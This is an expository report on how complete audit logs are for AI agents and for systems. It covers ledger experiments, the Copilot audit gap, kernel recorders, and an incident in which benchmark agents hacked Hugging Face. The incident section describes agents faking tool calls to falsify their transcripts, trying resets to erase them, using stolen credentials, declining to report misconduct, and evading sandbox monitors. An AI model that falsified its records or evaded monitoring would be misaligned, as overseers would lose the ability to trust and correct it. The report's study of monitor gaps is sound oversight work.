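| Records tested | False or altered records reported | Unaltered records flagged by the reverse check |
|---|---|---|
| Aider runs falsified during the run | 28 of 28 | 0 of 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 runs, with the originals available | 98 of 115 | Not measurable |
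| DeepSeek V4 Pro runs, each record read alone | 109 of 115 | 37 or 1 of 115, depending on the exemptions |
| GPT-5.5 runs, three harnesses, rules fixed beforehand | 64 of 66 | 0 of 84 |
| GPT-5.5 runs, two more harnesses, same rules | 52 of 56 | 0 of 56 |

Omissions, which the readers had failed to catch, were among the easiest alterations for the program to detect. It reported 43 of 44 in the DeepSeek runs and 29 of 30 in the first set of GPT-5.5 runs.

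The false-alarm rate in the DeepSeek runs is open to dispute. The reverse check flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records when it used only the exemptions that Dai and colleagues had named in advance, and one when it used every exemption they eventually adopted. Most of the 37 were flagged because a harness saves the last tool output of a run but never sends it to the model, so the model side of the ledger has no copy. The researchers had exempted this case for one format beforehand and extended the exemption to two more after reading the records.

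They then fixed all the rules before making the GPT-5.5 runs, and the reverse check flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The rules did flag every unaltered record when the researchers compared it with the ledger of a different task, so they weren't too lax to flag anything. But the 84 runs used harnesses whose formats had appeared in the earlier tests. For an auditor who meets a new format and hasn't yet learned what its harness normally adds, 37 in 115 may be a better estimate of the false-alarm rate than zero.

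The zero also applies only to the reverse check. The check for omissions reported missing material in 15 of the same 84 records, and in all 15 SWE-agent had in fact dropped calls. Four more records also lacked calls, but the check did not report them because of its reporting thresholds.

The last row of the table also needs a caveat. The preregistered script could not properly read one harness's exported database and found only three of that harness's eight omissions. It found all eight after the researchers decoded the export, and the total of 52 includes all eight.

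In an adversarial test, a model that had the rules and the ledger tried to add one undetected false entry to each of 100 records. The check caught every entry made of newly written text, but the attacker found a weakness in how it matched text. A one-line change fixed the weakness, and the repaired check caught all 50 attempts in the second round. The stricter rule also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness that the original rule had passed. Because the attacker only had to add entries, the test provides little evidence of how well the omission check would withstand an attacker who knew its thresholds.

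The ledger must hold a copy of each record it checks, plus about 8% more data. As built, it took up 2.78 times as much space as the records, because two of the harnesses rewrite their whole file at every step and the copying program kept every version. The proxy delayed each model call by about a millisecond.

### What the ledger misses

Exempting the last tool output from the reverse check stops the false alarms, but the check then can't detect a harness changing that output. If the run ends with a test, that output may be the result an auditor cares about most. Because of the exemption, one of the 66 GPT-5.5 alterations went undetected, a change from "failed" to "passed" in the final output. The environment side records the test program's exit code but not the text it printed.

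The omission check also misses very short commands, because a unit must have at least 20 characters to be compared. A command that prints a small file can be shorter than that, and so can one that deletes a folder of backups. The environment side would record the process that carried out the deletion, but the omission check doesn't compare those rows with the harness's record, so someone would have to look through them to find it.

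A harness can also give the model the same false information that it writes in its log. The false text then enters the ledger as part of the next request to the model, and both checks find a match. Dai and colleagues created this case by changing failed test results to passes before they reached the model or the record. Eleven of 14 runs had a failed result to change. A separate check compared the reported results with the exit codes on the environment side and caught all 11, with no false alarms in 14 ordinary runs.

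Most of these agents fixed the bug anyway. In the two runs where the bug remained, Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged from the harness's record that it wasn't fixed. When also given the ledger, it changed its answer to "fixed" both times. The ledger accurately recorded what the harness had sent to the model, but that content was false.

The most serious limit is that the operator owns the database and can remove the protections against deleting rows, even though the second writer is independent of the harness. The ledger therefore can't settle a dispute about the operator's honesty, just as the firm's own gateway log can't in the email case.

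### The model provider as a witness

The model provider handles every model call and can keep its own copy. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of all 708 calls in the 84 GPT-5.5 runs, within 24 hours of each call. Every copy matched the ledger's byte for byte, and the two checks produced the same findings when run on the provider's copies instead. Even if an operator altered a model reply in both the harness's record and the ledger, it could not edit the provider's copy.

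That protection works only when a copy exists. For two harnesses added later, the provider returned copies of only 192 of 268 calls and 234 of 316 calls. Every returned copy matched, but the remaining calls had no outside record to check against.

An operator who can't edit the provider's copy of a call may still be able to keep that copy from being stored, or delete it afterward. According to *Get chat completion*, a page in OpenAI's developer reference, the company returns a stored call only if the original request had the "store" setting switched on. MetaCPAN's *OpenAPI::Client::OpenAI::Path::chat completions completion id*, which documents a client library, describes a function that deletes stored calls.

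The researchers looked up each call by an identifier they already had. This confirms the calls in the ledger, but it can't reveal a call that the operator left out. To find omitted calls, an auditor would need the provider's own list of calls on the account, obtained without going through the operator. The provider would also have to store calls whether or not the customer asked for it.

Even a full set of copies would cover only what passed between the harness and the model. The provider doesn't observe which files changed on the operator's machine or which exit code a test returned. If the provider also runs the agent, its copies aren't independent.

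### PeerReview and accountable virtual machines

The provider is a useful witness because it took part in the exchange. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) had already applied this principle in a general system for networks of computers whose owners may not trust each other. Each computer logs the messages it sends and receives, and after each exchange both sides have proof of what the other logged.

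Suppose computer A sends a message to computer B. A first writes an entry for the message in its own log and extends its hash chain:

hₖ = H(hₖ₋₁ ‖ sₖ ‖ tₖ ‖ H(cₖ))

Here sₖ is the entry's sequence number, tₖ its type (in this case "send") and cₖ its content. A then sends B the message with the previous hash, the sequence number and a signature over sₖ and hₖ. B recomputes hₖ from the message it received and checks the signature. If the signature is invalid, B discards the message. Otherwise, B holds A's signed commitment to a log that contains this message at this position. B then logs the receipt and sends back its own signed commitment.

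If A later presents a log without the message, the log's hashes won't match the commitment that B holds. A can't avoid this by leaving the entry out from the start, because B would then reject the message. This is stricter than the arrangement with the model provider, which answers a harness's request whether or not the harness logs it.

Other computers act as witnesses for A. They collect its signed commitments, check that all of them fit a single log, and replay the log on a reference copy of A's software to see whether A behaved correctly. A computer that doesn't answer a challenge stays under suspicion until it does, and the others can refuse to deal with it in the meantime. When every computer is checked this thoroughly, the number of messages grows with the square of the number of computers. Accepting a small chance of missing a fault reduces this to roughly logarithmic growth.

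PeerReview can't expose a message between two dishonest computers if both omit it from their logs and it has no effect on an honest computer. It also can't check whether a computer reports the outside world correctly. In an example from Haeberlen and colleagues, a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale, but its log matches the messages it sent.

PeerReview also had to be built into each program. *Accountable Virtual Machines* (Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues, 2010) removed that requirement by running unmodified software inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer. The program that controls the virtual machine logs the machine's messages in the same way, along with any other input needed to repeat the run exactly, such as the timing of interrupts. An auditor replays the log on a trusted copy of the software, and any difference in behaviour reveals a fault.

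Haeberlen and colleagues applied this to cheating in the online game Counterstrike. They found that an audit would detect all 26 cheats they examined from the internet, although a determined cheater could rebuild 22 of them to have a chance of escaping detection. Each player's log grew by about 148 megabytes an hour after compression, and the frame rate fell by 13%. Replay can't verify inputs that come from the player's own machine, so a device that imitated a very skilled player's mouse could go unnoticed.

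The same approach could work for a harness. A model may answer the same request differently each time, but its replies reach the harness as messages, so an auditor could replay the harness with the logged replies instead of rerunning the model. To prevent the harness from dropping a reply, the model provider would have to sign its replies and require a signed log commitment in return. Websites and mail servers that an agent uses could do the same. But when an agent deletes a folder on its own machine, no other party receives a message, so only a recorder on that machine can provide a second account.

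## Incomplete records from deployed AI: Microsoft Copilot in 2025 and OpenAI's agents in 2026

In the Hearsay experiments, aider omitted replies because researchers forced it to, and SWE-agent dropped calls in test runs that nobody depended on. Incomplete records also occur in systems that companies use for real work. Sometimes an engineer has built a recorder that misses certain events, sometimes an agent that writes or summarizes a record makes a mistake, and sometimes an agent acts so that the record won't show what it did. A reader of the log may be unable to tell these causes apart, but they need different remedies. Repairing the recorder fixes a design mistake, but an agent that is trying to conceal its actions may look for another gap.

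### Copilot and the files missing from the audit log

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can find and summarize a company's documents for an employee. On July 4, 2025, Zack Korman of the security-training company Pistachio was trying to generate audit log entries to test a product when he noticed that Copilot sometimes used a file without any sign of this in the customer's log.

Korman explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won't Tell You* that the gap appeared when Copilot's answer didn't link to the file. This could happen by chance, but a user could also cause it by asking for an answer without a link. An employee about to join a competitor could therefore go through the company's documents without leaving a trail, although only those they already had permission to open.

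The pattern suggests that the software built the audit entry from the answer. Suppose two employees each ask for a summary of the same salary file, and only one answer includes a link. Copilot reads the file both times, but the log names it only once. This explanation is an inference, because Korman's account includes no statement from Microsoft about the cause.

Korman describes the resulting log as empty, while Office 365 IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* describes an audit event that lacked the file's name. In the terms of Nian and colleagues, an empty log would mean a lower action coverage rate, and a missing name would mean lower record fidelity. In either case, an auditor who searches for the salary file's name to find out who has read it will miss the second employee.

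The log records an ordinary file-access event when a person opens a file directly, but a Copilot interaction when Copilot reads the file for them. Korman thinks this is correct, since the person did not open the file. But it meant the customer had no separate file-access event to compare with Copilot's record.

A safer design would create the entry when the storage service returns the file, before the model starts writing its answer. The service already has the file's name, the user's account and the time, and the entry can still name Copilot as the reader. The flawed design let users partly control a log meant to monitor them, because a request about the wording of an answer changed what the log contained.

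Recording every access could create legal risk. Copilot may briefly open several files while it looks for an answer, and Office 365 IT Pros passes on a law firm's warning that each one could become relevant in a lawsuit. A company might therefore prefer a shorter log that lists only the files an answer cites, but that log couldn't establish which files Copilot read.

### Microsoft's response

Korman reported the flaw to Microsoft immediately. Copilot's behaviour had changed by July 10, while the company's tracking page still listed engineers as trying to reproduce the flaw. Microsoft scheduled the full fix for August 17 and rated the flaw "important", one level below the "critical" rating that would have led to a public notice.

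Korman asked when Microsoft would issue a CVE number, the public identifier for a security flaw. Microsoft replied that it assigns these numbers when customers have to take action, and that they would receive this fix automatically. After he pointed out that its written policy was different, Microsoft said the reason was the flaw's "important" rating. Korman accepts that this reason fits the policy, but he disagrees with the policy. On an August 14 call, Microsoft told him it had no plans to disclose the flaw. He later learned that Michael Bargury, the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had found and disclosed it a year earlier.

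Microsoft's reasoning suits a flaw that stops doing harm once the software is fixed, but a gap in an audit log can mislead people for as long as they rely on the log. A company investigating a leak from June 2025 will read entries from before the fix. If a file doesn't appear in those entries, that is only weak evidence that nobody read it through Copilot. The firm in the email case at least knew that it had lost an hour of the server's log, whereas a Copilot customer who had not been told about the flaw might conclude that the file was untouched.

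To test the repair, Office 365 IT Pros asked Copilot to summarize a document without linking to it or listing it as a reference. The audit record named the files Copilot had consulted. The test was a single request and covered only new entries. Nothing in Korman's account suggests that Microsoft restored entries that were already missing.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing models on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must break into a program using one specified flaw. It ran tens of thousands of agents, each supposedly isolated from the others. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the target programs can't be broken into using the specified flaw, which means many agents had impossible tasks.

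Agents discovered they could leave messages for one another on Artifactory, a server that supplied their software packages. About 1,200 of them used the main message board, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that they mostly wanted information about how ExploitGym scored its tasks. METR evaluates AI models independently of their developers, but for this inquiry it worked at OpenAI's offices and used data OpenAI supplied.

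The agents compromised parts of Hugging Face's production systems between July 11 and July 13. OpenAI recorded the agents' actions and reasoning throughout, but Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced a security incident on July 16. The next day OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the incident had affected its data.

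OpenAI and Hugging Face connected the events by comparing records. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, an alert on July 19 led its staff to examine an outside storage account that agents had been using. They found Hugging Face credentials among the files, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own investigation. That investigation had also found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same storage account. This was an unplanned instance of reconciliation in the sense used earlier.

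OpenAI had an earlier warning on June 27, when a monitoring tool detected unusual network activity. Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. OpenAI says its incident-response leaders did not recognize how significant the messages were at the time. A more complete log would not have solved that problem, because the staff had already found the board and misjudged it.

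### Which records the investigators used

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They and OpenAI's staff used records from several writers.

| Record | Who wrote it | Known gaps |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI's systems logged the actions; the models wrote the reasoning | Most lack some activity, some end early, and none gives the time of each action |
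| More than 70,000 messages and files from the main message board | The agents | Agents also used other channels, and may have been able to alter the board before OpenAI copied it |
| Files in the outside storage account | The agents | They show only what agents chose to store there |
| Hugging Face's findings | Hugging Face | They cover its own systems, not what happened inside OpenAI |

The agents wrote the message board for each other, not for an auditor, so METR could use it to measure how much the transcripts had missed. METR took 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. It concluded that the agents in its collection had produced well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board, but that the transcripts contained only a little over 90% of it. With a sample of 100, the margin of error on the 90% figure is about six percentage points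 either way.

Part of the loss had a technical cause. Resets returned an agent's machine to an earlier state and erased the latest part of the agent's transcript, but messages the agent had already posted stayed on the board. METR found that agents tried to trigger resets to clean up their transcripts, but saw no evidence that any had succeeded by July 13.

METR's check starts from messages, so it can't measure the loss of actions that produced no message. OpenAI's method of selecting transcripts created a similar limit. It found the first 285 or so by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR raised concerns about completeness, OpenAI searched for the name of the main board and supplied 1,196 more, some of them duplicates. An agent that never used that board could be missing from the larger set.

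Around 01:30 on July 12, a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment. METR could not determine why, but suspects that an outside process ended their runs. It also doesn't know how those agents would have tried to cheat in their final submissions. The times of individual actions are estimates, which METR checked against 20 exact times from OpenAI. OpenAI replaced the Artifactory installation on July 6. METR saw only one transcript and no copy of the board from before that date, although OpenAI says it preserved the old installation's storage.

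METR could not search OpenAI's systems itself. OpenAI stated that it had not redacted the transcripts, and METR noticed no sign that it had. The records are therefore good evidence of what the agents did, but weaker evidence that OpenAI disclosed everything. Hugging Face's findings are the only record in the table that neither OpenAI nor its agents wrote.

### Mistakes by the agents that read the transcripts

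Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, so METR had other AI agents read them. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. Another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

A third summarized an episode in which an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The summary did not make clear that the change was malicious and deceptive. METR found no specific evidence that the analysis agent had understated this on purpose, but could not rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol had lied elsewhere in its analysis.

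These are the incident's clearest examples of records left incomplete by an agent's apparent error. They also show how hard it is to distinguish error from concealment, because both can produce the same misleading summary. A researcher can correct that summary only if the original transcript still exists and someone has time to read it.

### Agents that falsified their own transcripts

Other agents deliberately made their records misleading and wrote down why. They had worked out how to produce the secret codes, or flags, that ExploitGym accepts as proof of a break-in. They believed an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained its flag in the wrong way, but OpenAI had not set up such a check.

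Between July 9 and July 11, agents developed and shared methods that made a transcript show one command while the machine ran another. METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. It expects the true share to be somewhat higher because its automated search missed some cases. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in altering their transcripts, or about 50% under looser criteria.

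A faked call makes the transcript record an event that never happened and omit the one that did. A hash chain over the transcript would still have verified. The agents could not reach the system that kept the transcripts, as far as METR could tell, but that system relied on information from software they had learned to control. They could therefore influence what it recorded without editing the entries themselves.

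The steps that prepared the faking stayed visible in the transcript, and every case METR found was a small, obvious test. METR saw no agent use the method to complete a larger plan. It also found agents editing or deleting log files on their own machines. Those files were separate from the transcripts that OpenAI kept, and many of the agents realized this.

There were a few signs of selective emission in the strict sense. One agent considered keeping a method off the message board, in case other agents rushed to use it and the service fixed the weakness. METR's search found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human to the misconduct, but none did. Some wrote in their reasoning that reporting was not their task or that they had no way to do it. Nobody had instructed them to report, so they broke no logging rule, but a safety system that depended on their reports would have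 received none.

### Written reasoning as a record

Most of what METR learned about the agents' motives came from their chain of thought, the text a model writes as it works through a task. Developers and investigators use this text to find out why an agent acted. The harness can store and seal all of it, but the model chooses what to write. Its completeness is even harder to check than an email log's, because there is no independent count of the considerations that influenced a decision.

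Reasoning can be missing from the text because the model did not need to write it down, or because the model left it out. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests for both. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, the technical report on the same tests, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected.

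According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The limit for models that AISI had tested earlier was about six minutes. The record can therefore be thin even when the model hides nothing, because it can reach the answer without writing out its reasoning.

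In a separate test, researchers told models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than older ones, but still struggled to do it over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models omit content from their reasoning in ordinary use, and a model that omits something because it was told to is not acting on an aim of its own.

Training may strengthen that ability. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that a model can gain control over its written reasoning through reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards, and through training on text produced by other models. OpenAI calls its measures imperfect, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they grow more intelligent.

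One response is to rely on an agent's actions instead of its written reasoning. AISI tested this by having models try to leave simulated sandboxes (restricted computing environments) while a monitor read only what they did. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without an alert in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The model was a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and the figure excludes the 64% of runs in which it refused to try. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complex actions. Since the monitor could miss escapes even with a record of the actions, an auditor who gives up on written reasoning also loses information that could help interpret those actions.

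Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) had already acknowledged in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that monitoring written reasoning misses some misbehaviour, and they recommended using it alongside other safety methods. On that view, incriminating reasoning can be strong evidence of misbehaviour, while innocent-looking reasoning is much weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

### How strong the evidence for deliberate omission is

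The faked tool calls are strong evidence that agents will falsify a record of their actions when they expect to gain from it, because the transcripts contain both the stated purpose and the result. The evidence that agents omit events to deceive people is much weaker. METR's searches found only rare and faint reasoning about avoiding detection by humans, and the clearest examples, such as the malicious change with a harmless description, involved the companies the agents were attacking.

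That finding rests largely on the agents' written reasoning. If some agents had planned to deceive OpenAI's staff but left the plan out of that reasoning, METR's searches could have produced the same result. This is less likely because the agents wrote openly about stealing credentials, cheating on their tasks and breaking rules they understood. METR also observed that agents which wanted to falsify their actions showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the whole transcript could have read it. AISI's finding that models struggle to keep content out of long texts also makes a hidden plan less likely, since these transcripts were extremely long. But hiding a short plan might require omitting only a few sentences.

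METR makes another argument against large-scale concealment. The faking it saw consisted of crude tests. If agents had progressed from those to tampering that leaves no trace, METR would expect to find some intermediate cases, and it found none. The argument is reasonable for this group of agents, because they developed their methods over several days and discussed them on a board that METR could read. It doesn't extend past July 13, where METR's inquiry ended. By July 19, agents had gained deeper access to OpenAI's own infrastructure, and METR did not examine transcripts from that period.

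The incident is also weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. About 95% of the agents involved ran on a single internal research model, which OpenAI had trained for persistence and for collaboration between agents. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards for the test, and the impossible tasks gave the agents a reason to cheat. These pressures are all weaker for an office assistant with an achievable task. Estimating a rate would require records of many incidents and a count of the runs in which nothing went wrong. The Decoder reported that METR has called on AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the findings.

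## Recording at the gateway or in the operating system: the guardscope measurements

OpenAI's agents could fake entries in their own transcripts because the system that kept them relied on software the agents had learned to control. The commands they hid still ran on a real machine, so a recorder placed elsewhere could have logged them. An operator can put a recorder inside the harness, on the network, in the operating system or beneath it, but none of these positions captures everything an agent does.

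### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a test for such components since Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, recommended the reference monitor to the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and any of them might write a program to reach files they weren't allowed to see. A reference monitor compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what that user may do. Anderson set three requirements:

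- Nobody can tamper with the monitor.
- Every attempt goes through it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

A reference monitor permits or refuses actions and a recorder only writes them down, but the same requirements apply to both. If an action can bypass the recorder, it may be missing from the log. If the agent can change the recorder, the agent has gained write authority. If the recorder is too large to check, nobody can be sure that it has neither weakness.

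Anderson applied the test to a Honeywell computer of the time. Its hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but programs relied on the operating system to read or write files. Most of the operating system ran with the hardware check switched off, so some actions bypassed the monitor. Treating the whole operating system as part of the monitor would have covered those actions, but the operating system contained 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to verify. A harness has a similar gap when it records a shell command but not the actions of the script that the command runs.

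Pirch and colleagues compare the harness to a kernel, the core of an operating system. A kernel carries out programs' requests to open files, start other programs and use the network, and the harness similarly mediates between the model and its tools. But in all four agents they tested, the code that controlled file access ran with the same privileges as the code that processed incoming text. If a recorder also runs with those privileges, anyone who takes over the text-processing code can probably reach the recorder.

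Even a small component can be hard to verify. In *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents*, Jing (2026) built a 1,635-line layer that checks and logs an agent's actions. Tests exposed four defects that a design review had missed, including one that let a file change between its approval and its execution. Testing has limits too. As Anderson points out, a team that tries and fails to break into a system knows only that it found no flaw.

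### How guardscope measures coverage

*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026) measured how close existing controls come to checking every action. A control is software that compares an agent's actions with a policy as they happen. The tested controls write an entry for each decision, so the results also indicate what a recorder in the same position could log.

They identified 15 kinds of path by which a model's decision can have an effect, such as an HTTP request to a tool server or a direct network connection. They drew up the list from real harnesses, in discussion with two AI models, and it may be incomplete. They compared eight arrangements: one with no control, three with a gateway, three with a control inside the harness (one of which also has a gateway), and one with a control in the kernel.

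Each test run had four steps:

1. The test program sent an action that the policy forbids and waited until the control had refused it and logged the refusal. Without this step, a control that was still starting up would have appeared to miss actions.
2. A real harness replayed 15 fixed actions. No model took part, so every run contained the same actions.
3. A separate sensor recorded what the kernel observed.
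4. A script compared the control's entries with the sensor's.

The script classed an action as checked if the control had evaluated it, as bypassed if it took effect without any evaluation, and as prevented if something outside the policy, such as a network block, had stopped it. If the control reported denying an action, the script searched the kernel record for traces of that action before accepting the report, which is reconciliation with the kernel sensor as the second writer.

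The 15 actions exercise only four of the 15 paths. Toyoda and colleagues worked out the results for the other eleven by analysing the designs, and testing could change those results.

### Coverage by placement

The table shows how many paths each arrangement should check according to the analysis. It leaves out paths whose outcome depends on how the operator sets up the system.

| Where the control is | Paths checked, out of 15 |
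|---|---|
| Nowhere | 0 |
| Gateway for HTTP tool servers | 1 |
| The same gateway, with other outgoing network traffic blocked | 1, and 1 prevented |
| Gateway for all tool servers, with other outgoing network traffic blocked | 3, and 1 prevented |
| Harness, with or without a gateway | 5 |
| Kernel | 13 |

Every control placed above the kernel misses five kinds of path, because their effects happen outside the exchange that a gateway or harness inspects. Adding a gateway to a harness control therefore does not catch any of the five, although it gives more detail about the actions that both can observe.

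The test runs agreed with the analysis for the actions they included. The simplest gateway recorded only HTTP tool calls. When the operator also blocked other outgoing traffic, the kernel record confirmed that two network actions the gateway could not observe did not take effect. Blocking a route can thus make a gateway's log more complete without increasing the range of actions the gateway can observe. The simplest gateway produced the same counts with a second harness, which suggests that the result depends on the gateway's position rather than on one harness's code.

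The kernel's 13 paths are an upper limit, because a kernel control detects an action only if its developers have attached a check, called a hook, at the relevant point. ActPlane, the kernel control that Toyoda and colleagues tested, checked only 7 of the 15 actions. It missed all seven tool calls and one network action.

The run with both a harness control and a gateway gave almost the opposite result, checking the seven tool calls but missing the other eight actions. Together, the two arrangements would have checked 14 of the 15 actions if each had behaved as it did separately. The analysis also supports combining them, because the only path entirely hidden from the kernel is a tool that works only in the harness's memory, where a harness control can observe it.

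Few operators seem to have such a combination. Toyoda and colleagues classified existing products and research systems, mostly from documentation. Gateways were the largest group, and ActPlane was the only kernel-level control.

These figures measure whether a control evaluated an action, not whether it made the right decision. They also depend on the kernel sensor, so an action that leaves no trace in the kernel can't be scored as bypassed because there is no sensor record to compare with the control's log.

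### One file read, recorded in four places

An agent that reads the file /data/r.txt would leave a different entry in each position:

- A gateway records a request for the tool "read_file" with the path /data/r.txt, along with the technical headers of the message.
- The harness's permission system records the same tool and path, and the turn of the session in which the model made the request.
- A policy engine that checks only the values passed to a tool records the text "/data/r.txt", without the tool's name or the session.
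- The kernel records that process p, started by process q, opened /data/r.txt.

Only the kernel entry shows that a program opened the file. The gateway and harness entries show what the model requested, but a faulty tool might have opened a different file. The kernel entry doesn't show which task the agent was working on, what the user had asked for or whether anyone had approved the request. If a backup program opens the same file a minute later, it leaves a similar entry, and the auditor has to work out from the process history which one belongs to the agent.

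Toyoda and colleagues could match the records because they had chosen each action's target in advance. An auditor of a live system doesn't know the targets in advance and must match entries by time, path and process. A long task may open thousands of files, including many that programs need in order to start.

Kernel recorders can also lose details within an entry. *Auditing Frameworks Need Resource Isolation* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports that Sysdig, a widely used kernel recorder, cuts off any value longer than 80 bytes. If the agent writes a long message to a file, the log will contain the write but only the start of the message. In the terms used earlier, the recorder has a high action coverage rate but low record fidelity. The environment-side record in the Hearsay experiments had a similar limit, since it included a test's exit code but not its printed output.

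### Events that kernel recorders leave out

A recorder in the kernel can fail to log an action that it could observe. One reason is that programs make so many system calls (requests to the kernel) that operators usually configure the recorder to log only some types.

*Rethinking System Audit Architectures for High Event Coverage and Synchronous Log Availability* (Gandhi, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) compared seven sets of logging rules with 164 published programs that attack the Linux kernel. The rules came from security standards, a Microsoft product and earlier research. Even the best set would have logged an average of 15.4% of the system calls in an attack. Five sets would have logged nothing for more than 40% of the attacks.

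Logging everything with ordinary tools adds heavy overhead and produces large logs. When Gandhi and colleagues set Linux's standard audit system to record every system call, the overhead for Memcached, which many websites use to store data in memory, reached 261%. A one-minute test produced 2.2 gigabytes of logs.

The other main reason is overload. The kernel holds new entries in a memory buffer until a separate program moves them to disk. If entries arrive faster than that program can handle them, the buffer fills up and the recorder discards some. Jiang and colleagues call a process that causes this a "super producer". They tested recorders with a script that generated events at different rates, on machines with 1 to 32 processor cores.

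In *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging*, Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues (2025) ran later tests on 36-core machines. The seven demanding workloads included a simulated mail server and the compilation of the Linux kernel.

| Recorder | Year of test | Events lost under heavy load |
|---|---|---|
| Linux Audit | 2023 | Nearly all |
| Sysdig | 2023 | 31–33% on 1 core, about 99% on 32 cores |
| LTTng | 2023 | None on 1 core, about 60–72% on 32 cores |
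| NoDrop | 2023 | None |
| QuickLog2 | 2025 | 31–98% |
| eAudit | 2025 | 0–4.9% |
| eAudit with cryptographic seals added | 2025 | 10–52% |
| Nitro | 2025 | 0–2.2% |

Sysdig and LTTng lost more events on larger machines because many cores fed them to a single program. Larger buffers helped only a little. Even with the largest buffers the machines could support, Sysdig lost up to 88% of events, LTTng 52% and Linux Audit more than 99%.

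The missing events can be the ones an auditor needs. Jiang and colleagues tested each recorder on a busy web server under two ways of allocating the processor, simulating 120 intrusions each time. In every set of 120, Sysdig, LTTng and Linux Audit recorded nothing about the intruder's connection in at least 107 intrusions, while NoDrop recorded the connection in all of them.

These loads were deliberately extreme, and an agent doing a normal task would usually produce fewer events. The 2025 test most like a coding agent's work is probably compiling a large program. QuickLog2 lost 31% of events in that test, while eAudit and Nitro lost essentially none. So an operator with a good recent recorder has much less reason to worry about accidental loss than one relying on Linux Audit.

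The results for eAudit show that protecting a log's integrity can make it less complete. In its original form, eAudit lost at most 4.9% of events but did not seal them. When Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues added cryptographic seals, the losses rose to between 10% and 52%. Their own system, Nitro, avoids most of these losses by letting each processor core seal its entries separately, so that cores don't wait for one another.

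A variant called Nitro-R reduces the work further by dropping repeated events before it seals the log. If the same process makes the same call with the same arguments several times within a second, Nitro-R keeps one entry. Dropping the repeats cut the overhead by an average of 34%, but it is also selective emission by design. The log would still show that a program had tried to open a file, but might not show how many times.

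NoDrop prevents log loss by making each thread, a single line of execution within a program, process its own entries. When a thread's buffer is full, the thread must process the entries before it can continue, so a program that generates too many events slows itself down and can't push other programs' entries out of the log. Programs ran 6.58% slower on average than on a machine with no recorder, but a mail-server benchmark slowed by 19 to 31% even when no program was generating too many events. Making a program wait for its recorder is milder than refusing the action if recording fails.

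If some loss is unavoidable, a recorder can still make it visible. *Sealing the Window*, by Mishra and Sekar, describes WinSeal, a recorder that numbers each event inside the kernel and derives the key for the event's seal from that number. An entry lost after numbering leaves a gap in the sequence, and later entries can still be verified, unlike in older designs. Like the numbering schemes described earlier, WinSeal can't reveal an event that never received a number.

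Logs outside the kernel can also be overloaded. Jing's agent ledger lost 9.66% of records when two processes wrote to it at once and 31.32% when eight did, without any warning. An operator that runs many agents on one shared log could lose records the same way, even if every agent tries to record everything.

### Recording beneath the operating system

Anyone who gains full control of the kernel can also change its recorder. Entries still in memory are especially exposed, because the intruder may delete them before they reach safe storage. WinSeal reduces the time entries are exposed to less than 10 milliseconds by sending them to a remote server. It slowed demanding tests by 9.5%, or by 15% when it also added seals.

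*HardLog* (Ahmad, Lee and Peinado, 2022) uses a separate audit device attached to the machine. For rare, security-critical events, the device must receive the entry before the event can go ahead. Waiting for the device every time would be too slow, so entries for frequent events may arrive up to 15 milliseconds late. Gandhi and colleagues found that even a simple attack could tamper with entries in about 5 milliseconds.

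Their own design, OmniLog, instead protects entries in main memory. It uses a hypervisor, software that runs beneath the operating system and can block the operating system's access to part of the memory. On Arm processors, it uses a protected mode called TrustZone. The kernel writes an entry for each system call, and a small trusted program stores the entry in the protected memory before the call proceeds. Another trusted component later copies the entry to a disk that the kernel can't access.

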